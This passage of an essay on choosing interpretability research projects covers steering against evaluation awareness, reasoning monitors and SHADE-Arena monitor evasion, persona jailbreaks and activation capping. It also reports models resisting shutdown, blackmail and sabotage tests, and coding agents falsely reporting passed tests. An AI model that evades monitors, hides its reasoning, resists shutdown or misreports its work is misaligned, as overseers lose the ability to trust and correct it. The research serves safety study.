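For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used steering again, with better controls. It made four evaluation-awareness vectors from contrasting prompts, including some from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, and applied them at the same strength. As controls, it made vectors from similarly constructed but irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. One of the four evaluation-awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour in automated multi-turn tests, mostly by making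 the model more willing to help with harmful requests. The other three and the controls had much smaller effects. On tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector.

They then checked whether steering had removed the awareness or only the mentions of it. They used an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations, on 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. Steering almost eliminated open mentions of a test, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. That share may be an overestimate, because a single positive reading among the 50 was enough for a transcript to count. If it is accurate, the low rate of misbehaviour under steering is less reassuring than it looks, because the model often still registered that it was in a test.

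Anthropic also suggests that noticing a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. In that case, the model would show the same caution in real use, and removing that caution would make it look worse than it is. Steering can't show which explanation is true.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) places its analyses of model internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. Steering suits this role because it is better at showing that a test result may be misleading than at giving the correct figure.

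### When to build a new method

Method minimalism still allows for new techniques. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls better methods a high priority, but recommends starting from a well-motivated proxy task where the standard methods have already proved insufficient. Researchers should then work out why those methods fail, change something to address the cause, and compare the result with the original methods. The silent evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 is a good candidate because there is a specific failure, and researchers can measure whether a new technique reduces it.

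A researcher can contribute without inventing anything, by showing which existing method works on a new problem. New problems keep appearing, and often a standard method would solve them but nobody has tried it properly.

Comparing a method with baselines matters most when the method is the project's contribution. If the contribution is an explanation, such as an account of what a model learns when it is trained to reason at length, the researcher mainly has to show that the explanation predicts something. She doesn't have to show that she used the best possible method to find it.

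### A fair comparison

The baselines should include the methods a practical person would try first, usually prompting and fine-tuning, which often performed best in AxBench. The researcher should tune these baselines as carefully as her own method.

She also has to compare the methods under equal conditions. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, Anthropic set all the SAE vectors to a standard strength but didn't standardise the vectors from contrasting prompts in the same way. That was good enough for finding out whether evaluation awareness mattered, but it would be a poor way to decide which kind of vector is better, because a difference in results might come from the difference in strength. The Opus 4.6 experiment improved on this by using a common scale.

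The results being compared also have to use the same measure of success. If a model looks through some files and then accepts the shutdown, DeepMind counts the run as a failure to comply, while Palisade doesn't count it as resistance. Comparing DeepMind's 7% compliance rate with Palisade's sabotage rates would therefore greatly exaggerate how often Gemini resists shutdown.

A control that should have no effect is useful because almost any intervention changes a model somehow. A vector made from sentences about trains is a better control than a random direction, since it is produced by the same procedure as the real vector and differs only in meaning.

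Finally, a method can outperform others because it was tuned to a few examples. Trying the shutdown prompts on OpenAI's models was one way to guard against this. Another is to repeat the experiment with different random seeds (the arbitrary starting points of a training run), as Orgad and colleagues recommend. If the new method still does better, the researcher can ask whether its advantage is worth the extra time and computing power.

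### Will the simple methods keep working?

The main objection to method minimalism is that simple methods depend on features of present models that could disappear. Written reasoning is the clearest example. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, which is another AI model. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 1.5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and 43% when it could not. Anthropic attributes the 1.5% to mistakes by the monitor. Reading the reasoning was so effective because the model always gave itself away there.

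The newer models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, however, do not reliably mention the side task in their reasoning, according to the Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic suggests two possible causes: both models learned partly from reasoning written by earlier models, and both sometimes put what looks like reasoning into their visible answers instead.

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6's reasoning contained a hidden code. It had another model paraphrase the reasoning from 11,000 maths transcripts, then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Both did about equally well on a maths competition. If the exact wording had carried hidden information, paraphrasing should have destroyed it, and the copy trained on the paraphrases should have done worse. This is good evidence that the reasoning is readable, at least in maths, but it doesn't show that the reasoning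 is complete. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* raises the same limitation for a later model, arguing that monitors of written reasoning miss anything the model doesn't write down.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 more often mentioned that it was being tested than Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview did, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, TheZvi had predicted that future Opus models would get better at recognising tests but mention it less.

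Nanda's team can reply that method minimalism means using the simplest method that works, so researchers should try something else if reading the reasoning stops working. The team says it would welcome even a highly complex technique, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, if it verifiably succeeded on an important task. The researchers also didn't have to trust Gemini's reasoning in the shutdown investigation, because they used it to form a hypothesis and then tested that hypothesis by changing the prompt. A misleading explanation would probably have failed that test.

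This answers the objection only if researchers notice when a simple method has failed. A monitor can find nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning either because the model is harmless or because the model left something out. New methods also take time to develop, so waiting until the old ones have clearly stopped working would be risky.

Researchers can prepare for the time when a model's reasoning is no longer informative by practicing on a model whose reasoning still is. They can hide the reasoning from the investigator, then use it to check the investigator's answer. SHADE-Arena already provides most of what they would need. Sonnet 4.5 evaded the monitor 1.5% of the time when its reasoning was visible and 43% of the time when it wasn't. Researchers could judge a probe or any other new method by how much of that gap it closes.

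## How long should an open-ended exploration run?

Some interpretability projects start with a task, such as closing the SHADE-Arena gap, and the researcher then looks for a method. Others start with only a puzzle, such as why models make things up, and nobody knows at the outset how an answer would be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls the first kind focused, because a proxy task guides decisions from early on. It calls the second kind exploratory, because curiosity guides decisions and a proxy task comes at the end as a check. Casademunt and Juang's work on fine-tuning was focused, because they kept the same task as one method after another failed. In an exploratory project, the researcher may replace the question as well as the method.

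Nanda's team considers exploration harder than focused work because it takes more "research taste", a feel for which threads are worth following. If someone has explored several times without confirming anything interesting, the team advises doing focused work for a while, since the skills carry over.

### A two-week limit

Time-boxing means fixing in advance how long an exploration may run before someone reviews it. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if it shows no promise. The team calls this target ambitious and expects the right length to vary with the number of people on the project and how long the experiments take.

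Until the time is up, the researcher can follow her curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks. Every few days, she should ask what the main idea is and whether she has been sidetracked. At the end, she reviews the work, ideally with someone outside the project, and looks for a proxy task on which her insights make a difference. If she can't find one after a real effort, that is a bad sign. She may extend the exploration only once, for another fixed period.

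Suppose a researcher spends two weeks reading sessions in which a coding agent falsely reported that its tests had passed. She notices that many of them were long sessions in which the software had replaced the record of the agent's earlier work with a summary to save space. She can then predict that keeping the full history will make false reports rarer, and test this on new sessions. If she has only found strange transcripts and has no prediction to test, she gets one extension and then moves on.

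Choosing a test after seeing the results is usually bad scientific practice, because a researcher can pick one that her idea is bound to pass. Nanda's team allows it here. The risk is tolerable if she runs the test on new data and the result could contradict her idea.

The limit is also flexible. The team says researchers can treat it as a check-in after two weeks and carry on if they still have ideas or see progress, provided they do so deliberately. They can also keep a hard problem and try a new approach to it every two weeks. Work on new architectures needs longer periods because feedback takes longer. The team thinks, from experience rather than data, that many researchers persist too long with unproductive threads. In the earlier *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda described the question of when to persist and when to pivot as far from settled.

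### Failing fast

In his December 2025 talk, Nanda argued that researchers need something that helps them "fail fast", because most of what they could work on won't be fruitful. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Nanda's team credits as an influence, had already described a version of this idea in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also contributed.

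Steinhardt considers a project with several parts that must all succeed. It is tempting to do the easy parts first, but if a hard part then turns out to be impossible, the earlier work is mostly wasted. He recommends starting with the part that would reveal a failure fastest. If a part takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment while the work is going on, then failures arrive at the rate

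*λ = −ln p / T*.

In his example, an easy part takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes 240 minutes and has a 40% chance. The failure rates are about 0.0035 and 0.0038 per minute, so the hard part should come first by a narrow margin. If failures show up only when a part is finished, the easy part should come first, because starting with it saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, while starting with the hard part saves 0.6 × 30 = 18.

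This differs from the rule for choosing among methods, which starts with the method that has the highest chance of success per day. That rule applies when any one method would be enough, but here a single failure ends the project.

It is better still to test quickly whether a part can work before building it properly. A researcher can inspect a few thousand examples before she builds a whole dataset. She can also put a "cheating" version of one component into a system, such as one that looks up the right answers, to see how well the system could perform at best. Someone who plans to train an SAE on a coding agent's activations could first check whether the agent makes enough false reports to study.

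Steinhardt also warns that a failed experiment may have covered only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so it is weak evidence against the idea unless the researcher knows why it failed. He once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, although he had the data to see this after a couple of weeks. At a two-week review, researchers should therefore check whether anything has worked and, if nothing has, try to work out why.

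### When does an early check pay?

Suppose one direction in ten is productive, and following any direction to its end takes 12 weeks. A researcher who finishes everything she starts completes 52 / 12 = 4.3 directions a year, for an average of 0.43 successes.

Now suppose she reviews each direction after two weeks. She keeps 80% of the productive ones and 20% of the unproductive ones, so she continues with 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of directions, each for another ten weeks. The average direction then takes 2 + 0.26 × 10 = 4.6 weeks, so she can try 11.3 a year. Since 8% of all directions are productive and pass the review, she has about 0.90 successes a year, more than twice as many as before.

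The result depends heavily on how many productive directions look promising after two weeks. If only 30% do, she has about 0.38 successes a year and would have done better without the review. Calling this share *s*, the two policies are equal when

*0.1s / (2 + 10(0.1s + 0.18)) = 0.1 / 12*,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.35.

A researcher whose results come slowly can also review later. Suppose 30% of productive directions show signs of progress after two weeks and 60% after four, and she still mistakenly keeps 20% of unproductive ones. A four-week review then gives her about 0.53 successes a year, more than a two-week review or no review.

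The example counts every success equally, but a direction that shows nothing for two months might lead to something much more important, and Nanda's team concedes that the biggest insights may come from undirected exploration. The example also assumes a steady supply of ideas. With the two-week review, the researcher needs about 11 ideas a year instead of four, and the later ones may be worse. The example also ignores the time she loses whenever she switches. If she needs a week to set up the experiments and read the earlier work, she has only one week left to explore.

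The example's other omissions make the review look better or worse than it is. Dropped directions contribute nothing in the example, but in practice they can teach her what to try next. Few researchers would spend 12 weeks on a hopeless direction, even without a scheduled review, so the true gain from the review is probably smaller.

Nobody seems to have measured these shares for interpretability. *Exploit or Explore?* used records from structural biology labs to simulate what would have happened if the labs had not explored, and the simulated output and citations were substantially lower. This is evidence for spending some resources on uncertain projects to learn how good they are. But those labs were determining the shapes of molecules and could tell whether they had succeeded. Interpretability researchers often can't tell, so their early checks are likely to be less accurate.

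### What reasoning training teaches

Three explorations show how a vague question can turn into a test. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin carried out the comparison of models before and after reasoning training, as part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to the DeepMind team, which supervised them and calls its account stylised, they began with a simple measure of how far a reasoning model and its base model (the model before that training) disagree about the next token, the KL divergence:

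*D = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))*.

Here *p(x)* is the reasoning model's probability for token *x*, *q(x)* is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. *D* is zero where the models agree completely. On text written by the reasoning model, large values of *D* were rare, and many came at the start of sentences such as those beginning with "Wait". After further tests, they guessed that the base model could backtrack but couldn't identify when to do so.

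They found a proxy task only after that. The task was to make the base model perform like the reasoning model with as little help as possible. Steering was a natural way to help, since *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) had shown that a vector could make a reasoning model backtrack more or less often.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting hybrid. A very small SAE sorts the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking an intermediate result, and the researchers train a steering vector for each kind in the base model. The base model writes the text. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the SAE identifies the kind of step the reasoning model is taking, and the matching vector steers the base model towards it.

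The researchers measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

*gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)*.

The answer depended on how the reasoning models were trained. For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct solutions, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap while steering about 5–12% of tokens. For models trained by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger one, they recovered an average of 11%. The fairest comparison uses two reasoning models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model scored about 69% and both reasoning models scored about 97%. The hybrid reached 95.5% with the model trained by reinforcement learning and 78.4% with the distilled one.

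The proxy task confirmed the original guess but also showed that it fits one kind of training much better than another, though the paper's title still refers to thinking models in general. The reason for the difference is less certain. Venhoff and colleagues think distillation teaches new ways of reasoning, but acknowledge that they may have failed to find the right vectors in those base models.

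The controls make it unlikely that the reasoning model is supplying the answers, even though it runs alongside the base model the whole time. When the researchers applied the vector for a randomly chosen kind of step, the recovery fell from about 77% to 20–28% in the two pairs they tested. When they used random directions in place of the trained vectors, the hybrids did worse than the base models alone.

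### Names that a model recognises

Obeso and Ferrando first noticed SAE components for recognised names by chance. With colleagues, they then searched for such components systematically in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

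For each SAE component, they calculated the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names, and did the reverse to find components for unknown names. They ranked components by their lowest score across the four categories, so a component that worked only for films would rank badly. The best component for known names responded to "Michael Jordan", and the best one for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan".

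The researchers then tested the components on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the "known" component to make it invent answers instead reduced refusals only slightly. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally uses it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was very strong, about twice the size of the activations, so the researchers compared it with steering by ten random components.

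The SAEs were trained on the base model, but the components changed how often the chat model refused. This suggests that chat training made use of something the base model had already learned. Nanda's team thinks the project mattered mostly as evidence that researchers can use SAEs to discover unexpected things, and less for what it revealed about hallucinations. If Ferrando and Obeso had set out to reduce hallucinations, they might have judged the same result a modest success, or missed it.

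### What is the Assistant?

The third project, led by Christina Lu with Jack Lindsey, began with a vaguer question. Developers train a language model to play a helpful character, usually called the Assistant, and Lu's team wanted to know what that character is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three open models to play 275 characters, including a jester, a ghost and a lawyer, and asked each character the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations to get a vector for each role, then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the ordinary Assistant sat near the consultant end. They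 then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the Assistant to get a direction that other researchers could reproduce.

Steering showed that the direction affects behaviour. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

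The models also moved along this direction without any steering. They stayed close to the Assistant when simulated users wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This gave the team a practical task, which was to stop the drift without making the model less capable. The solution, activation capping, sets a minimum *τ* for the activation's component along the Assistant direction *v*, a vector of length one:

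*a′ = a − v · min(a · v − τ, 0)*.

If *a · v* is above *τ*, nothing changes. If *τ* is 5 and *a · v* is 3, the formula adds 2*v* and brings the value back up to 5.

In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers cut harmful answers to a set of jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The jailbreaks all worked by giving the model a harmful character to play, so they suited the method. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same evaluations, so the reported reduction is probably somewhat too high.

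A two-week limit might have stopped this project. Even a two-week extension would have given it only four weeks, and Nanda's team doesn't say when the first promising sign appeared or how long the other two explorations took. All three explorations also succeeded. To judge whether two weeks is a good limit, we would need to know which directions researchers dropped and how many of those someone else later made work.

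### Jack Lindsey's looser approach

Lindsey's team at Anthropic usually works the way Lu's project did. Nanda and colleagues describe the team's method as taking an interesting question and messing around with features, probes and steering until the answer emerges. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

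The project on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 started as open-ended exploration, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. Elsewhere, the DeepMind post presents the same project as a worked example of focused research, with neat steps from theory of change to proxy task, so a project can evidently look more planned afterwards than it was.

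A proxy task would also have given the team limited guidance. The obvious proxy was stopping the model from mentioning tests, but several vectors did that completely without leading to blackmail. The researchers had to keep exploring to understand why the vectors differed.

Nanda's team thinks two advantages justify this freedom for Lindsey's group. The group is among the first to examine the internals of new Anthropic models and can read private training transcripts, so it has a good chance of finding something wherever it looks. It also has excellent research taste. Nanda's team doesn't expect most of its readers to have these advantages.

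The invented example supports the point about access. If eight directions in ten are productive instead of one, the two-week review raises the yearly total only from about 3.5 successes to 3.8. It also reduces the total if fewer than 60% of productive directions show early signs, compared with 35% when one direction in ten is productive. Good taste is less clearly a reason to skip reviews, since a researcher who has it should also be better at recognising early signs. But she probably reviews her own work informally every day, so a scheduled review would add little.

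Lu's project doesn't fit the condition about access very well, because its published experiments used models that anyone can download. It probably depended more on good judgement, or on a question that few people had studied in this way.

### Starting with a tentative task

Nanda's team often recommends mixing the two approaches, especially to less experienced researchers. The researcher picks a robustly useful setting and a tentative proxy task, works on the task for a few days, and then keeps or changes it depending on what she has learned.

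The team did this with transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro. Anything the model learned in that training should show up in them, but it wasn't obvious what they were good for. One tentative North Star was to discover weird behaviour in future models, so they looked for weird behaviour in this one. Another was to find out whether such training causes evaluation awareness, so they looked for signs of it. They found some, along with what looked like frustration, such as the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". These findings don't show that training caused the awareness, so the next step would be to check whether training rewarded it.

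In his talk, Nanda used these transcripts as an example of the interesting things people find by playing around in a good setting. However, the post reports that the work was much less productive before the team had a North Star in mind.

A tentative task makes an early review more reliable because the researcher knows what progress would look like. It can also make her overlook things unrelated to the task, so she should be ready to change it. With the coding agent, she might start by trying to predict from the first half of a session whether the final report will be false. If she finds after three days that most false reports follow a crash of the test program, she can switch to a better task, such as testing whether the agent's activations register the crash.

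## How does the choice depend on who is doing the research?

A project can have a clear North Star and a good proxy task and still be wrong for a particular researcher, because someone else is better placed to do it. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda said his team at Google DeepMind starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps what it considers essential. From what remains, the team picks the problems on which interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage.

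Comparative advantage, a term from economics, depends on what each person would otherwise be doing. Suppose that in a year a researcher at an AI company could complete either six studies of open models or four studies of training using the company's private records. An academic could complete either four studies of open models or one study of training using public data. If each splits the year evenly, together they complete five studies of open models and 2.5 of training. If the academic studies only open models, the company researcher can add a fifth study of them in two months and complete about 3.3 studies of training in the other ten. So she should leave most of the work on open models to the academic, even though she is faster at both kinds of study.

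### Five possible advantages

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists five advantages that Nanda's team sees in itself and expects many other interpretability researchers to share.

| Advantage | What it involves | A project that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Working with internals | Reading or changing activations, which has different strengths and weaknesses from standard machine learning | Building a cheap probe that watches for misuse |
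| Deep dives | Explaining one behaviour more thoroughly and reliably than others would | Confirming a suspected case of misbehaviour, or looking for flaws in someone else's method |
| Scientific mindset | Testing rival explanations when nobody knows the right answer | Finding out whether self-preservation drives a model to blackmail people |
| Qualitative insight | Picking out the main factors behind a particular response | Working out why Gemini resisted being shut down |
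| Unsupervised discovery | Turning up hypotheses that nobody would have thought of | Looking for unexpected representations, such as the board inside the Othello network |

The team thinks any one of these strengths can be enough. From time to time, it identifies important areas that match some of them and looks for projects there, but it doesn't go through the list for every project.

These are advantages over other people in machine learning, so they depend on who those people are. Nanda's team admits that a scientific mindset is hardly unique to interpretability. The team has the impression that interpretability researchers are more likely to have this mindset than people who build the most advanced language models, but that the gap with academic machine learning is smaller. An interpretability researcher may therefore stand out for careful experiments at a company but not at a university.

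Personal fit matters too. In July 2025 Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that interpretability attracts a disproportionate number of safety researchers, partly because its puzzles are appealing and partly because it has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. But he thought that people in AI safety worry too much about which areas are neglected and wrongly assume that anyone can switch fields without becoming less effective. He expected to do much worse work elsewhere, because quick feedback motivates him and he finds the problems beautiful. He advised people without such a preference for interpretability to choose a more neglected area.

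### Inside an AI company

Company researchers can study a new model before its release and see how their colleagues trained it. Nanda's team counts access to frontier models, their training data and plenty of computing power among its significant advantages. To investigate the false test report, a company researcher could search the transcripts of the coding agent's training for similar reports and check whether training rewarded them. An outsider would have to infer from the finished model whether training had encouraged such reports.

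Company researchers can also take their findings directly to the people who decide what to release. Nanda told Wiblin that he wants his team to tell decision makers when a demonstration seems frightening but isn't, so that they will believe the team when one is. This makes it worth investigating cases that may well have a dull explanation. For example, Nanda's manager had always thought the shutdown behaviour was boring, and Nanda concluded afterwards that the manager was right.

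On the other hand, company researchers often have to work in a large, complex codebase that hundreds of other people are changing. Nanda says weak engineering skills are one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers. Company researchers' special access also covers only their own company's models, so DeepMind couldn't examine the OpenAI models that kept resisting shutdown.

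### At a university

Most interpretability methods require a model's weights and activations, so academics mainly study open-weight models, which anyone can download. But as Orgad and colleagues point out, researchers often justify interpretability by the risks of the most powerful models, which companies usually keep closed. Academics therefore have to argue that their findings will transfer to closed models, or choose questions for which transfer matters less.

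One such question is whether a published result means what people think it means. Bau's university group once edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the researchers appeared to have replaced one fact with another. But later work showed that when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model also answered Rome. Nanda told Wiblin that such an edit can drown out the old fact without removing it. He sees a similar problem in attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, which often only suppress it. Researchers can find flaws like this without access to the latest model, and the findings matter to anyone planning to use the technique.

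Academics need less computing power for interpretability than for most other research on language models. They usually don't have to train a language model, and they can train a compute-intensive tool such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) once, then use it many times with little further computation.

A doctoral student at a university can also spend years on a narrow topic that no company would fund. For example, she could train open models to misreport their test results in several ways, then find out which detectors work on all of them. Nanda, who has no doctorate, still thinks getting one is often a bad idea, because it takes four to six years that a student could spend gaining experience at a company, and because pressure to publish can discourage her from admitting the limitations of her work.

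### Starting out

Newcomers usually can't tell whether a project is promising, and Nanda advises them not to worry about this at first. He sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. A beginner finds out within minutes or hours whether her experiment runs, but it can take weeks to learn whether she was right to drop a project and months to learn whether her idea was good. He recommends practising the skills that give fast feedback first, and meanwhile getting ideas from a mentor or extending a published paper.

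In 2025 Nanda suggested that beginners spend at most a month on the basics and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. For example, they could repeat the experiment on the refusal direction with a newer model. After that, they can work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop each project at the end unless it seems really promising. This rule is stricter than his own team's, which is to drop a direction if it shows no promise. The stricter rule makes sense for beginners because their first projects are usually badly chosen.

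*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises early-stage researchers to start with a tentative proxy task rather than rely on curiosity alone. Beginners' poor judgement is also a good reason to do this. Nanda warns that novices often become convinced of a direction long before they can recognise a bad one. A proxy task gives them a result that doesn't depend on how convinced they are.

He still wants beginners to practise open-ended exploration, and tells them they don't need a plan for it. This is consistent with the other advice, because a three-day project that fails loses only a few days, and its main purpose is to teach the researcher. For example, a beginner could read fifty transcripts from an open coding model, guess why some end in a false report, and change the prompts to test her guess.

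A mentor can help a researcher develop judgement faster. Nanda suggests that she rate her ideas out of ten before seeing her mentor's ratings, then ask about the largest differences. He also recommends writing to the first author of a paper rather than its most famous one, who probably has less time.

### What publication rewards

Academics and newcomers usually need publications for their careers, so reviewers' preferences influence which projects they choose. Orgad and colleagues complain that reviewers favour new methods over useful applications, but they don't measure what reviewers accept or reject.

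At the 2025 actionability workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough. This share depends on how many people review each paper. If every paper had three independent reviewers, complaints in only about 8% of reviews would produce the same figure. We also can't infer from it what share of all interpretability research lacks practical value, because the workshop's reviewers were probably looking for actionability and authors had a reason to emphasise it.

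Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied the field's influence in much more detail. They collected all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and sorted more than 500 papers by theme, most of which drew heavily on well-known interpretability work.

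Orgad and colleagues cite this study as evidence that interpretability's influence is mainly conceptual, and some of its results support this. Other papers cite the most influential interpretability work mostly as background and less often for its methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper.

But Mosbach and colleagues themselves reached a more favourable conclusion. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. They also examined outside papers that drew heavily on one of the subfield's ten most-cited works, and more than a third of these proposed new methods. Among survey respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Mosbach and Mor Geva also worked on the paper by Orgad and colleagues, so the two papers don't come from opposing groups.

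The study has several limits:

- **Its definition is broad.** It covers any work that seeks a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, including work that never examines a model's internals.
- **It leaves out important venues.** The starting set excludes the main machine learning conferences, as well as the blogs and forums where much mechanistic interpretability appears.
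- **Citations are weak evidence of influence.** A program judged how much each cited paper mattered. Even a strong influence doesn't show that the later researchers would have done anything differently without it, which is what Orgad and colleagues require of an action.
- **The survey says little about products.** About 41% of respondents were doctoral students, and only one was an industry practitioner who didn't do research.

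One respondent pointed out that the survey asked whether interpretability was useful, not whether it was the best use of limited time and resources. This problem matters even more for choosing projects.

Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these researchers may be judging the average paper, while others may mostly read the best-known ones. If so, a researcher who estimates her project's impact from famous papers will probably be too optimistic.

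A researcher can partly avoid the conflict between doing useful work and publishing by introducing a new method and showing that it solves a practical problem. Orgad and colleagues argue that this demonstration also strengthens the scientific claim, because a method that works in practice is less likely to reflect a quirk of the analysis. However, the demonstration takes extra work that reviewers may not reward.

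### Is the pragmatic advice only for company teams?

Nanda's team works at Google DeepMind, so its advice might not suit people elsewhere. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team replies that it considers its access and computing power when choosing its own projects, but largely left them out of its general advice. It also says that people outside the big AI companies, including Jacob Steinhardt and Stephen Casper, have argued for a broadly similar approach.

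The team's examples partly support this reply. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reading Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts required company access, but MATS trainees used open models to study fine-tuning, reasoning and name recognition. Nanda also told Wiblin that anyone could have done research like the shutdown investigation by reading an open model's reasoning. However, the trainees had supervisors from DeepMind who could suggest problems and tell them when to change direction. Their results show that good projects don't need a company's models, but are weaker evidence about what people can do without an experienced mentor.

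A commenter on the post thought the approach suited large labs particularly well, because they have the resources for a series of impressive proxy tasks, though it wasn't necessarily a bad fit elsewhere. This seems right, because a large team can spread its risks. If it tries ten directions and drops eight, it still has two results. A doctoral student who spends two weeks on each of eight directions and drops them all has used 16 weeks and may have nothing to submit. She can reduce this risk by choosing questions where a negative result would also be informative. Nanda says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, but a conference reviewer may not.

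Outsiders also depend on other people to use their findings. If a student develops a better lie detector on an open model, only the company that runs a closed model can apply it there. Orgad and colleagues report that people outside interpretability rarely adopt methods that require specialist knowledge, especially when simpler alternatives exist. An outsider whose North Star concerns closed models therefore has an extra reason to prefer simple methods and to publish code that a company's engineers can run.

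## What is the case for putting fundamental understanding first?

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind doesn't want every interpretability researcher to follow its advice. Its members disagree about how much undirected basic science the field needs, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* they accept that some researchers should do it. They expect this work to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind.

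Ambitious interpretability aims at a full or nearly full understanding of how networks work. Its defenders think a focus on practical projects undervalues that understanding. Some argue that it will make AI safer in ways that present tools can't. Others doubt that researchers should choose questions by their foreseeable uses at all.

### Explanations that fit the same behaviour

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, begins *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* with the problem of telling hypotheses apart. For example, a scheming model can be hard to tell from a harmless one because the two may behave alike. Gao compares two ways of finding a bug. A programmer can add print statements, which display a few values each time the program runs, and slowly build a confusing and possibly misleading picture. If she inspects the running program with a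 debugger instead, she may suddenly notice that many of her assumptions were wrong.

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic had already given a reason to start from the smallest parts of a network. He describes an image classifier that has a detector for dog heads, while an earlier layer has detectors only for features such as snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will still find a "dog head detector", because those features together predict a dog head very accurately. A researcher who starts from a plausible idea about the whole network can easily find similar evidence for it, even if it is wrong.

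Claims about a small enough circuit can be checked by mathematical reasoning. Olah hopes that when researchers need to check a larger claim, they will be able to break it down into claims about circuits. Mathematicians have a similar foundation in their axioms, although they rarely work from the axioms directly.

Nanda's team used to think methods that use a model's internals were inherently more rigorous. It now thinks that any method can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to falsify hypotheses and combining several sources of evidence. Its shutdown investigation shows the strengths and limits of this approach. Editing the prompt was enough to stop Gemini from resisting shutdown, but two explanations for the resistance still fitted every version of the experiment.

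The geometry problem that Claude Opus 4.6 kept getting wrong is better evidence for Gao's argument. The model's written reasoning gave a demon as the cause, while an attribution graph suggested that the cause was a memorised answer. Gao counts the research behind such graphs as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on the largest models. His argument therefore already has some practical support, although attribution graphs explain only part of what a model does.

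### Knowledge that carries over to later models

Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. If developers understand why a safety technique works, it is more likely to keep working, or they may at least get some warning before it fails. Otherwise they are like someone who fixes software by switching settings on and off until it runs. Gao says people already know that many pragmatic approaches will break and hope these approaches will last long enough.

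Steering against evaluation awareness is an example of this worry. It increased misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a few months later most of the steering vectors had little effect on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic couldn't tell why. Knowing how models recognise a test, and what they do with that information, might have explained the difference.

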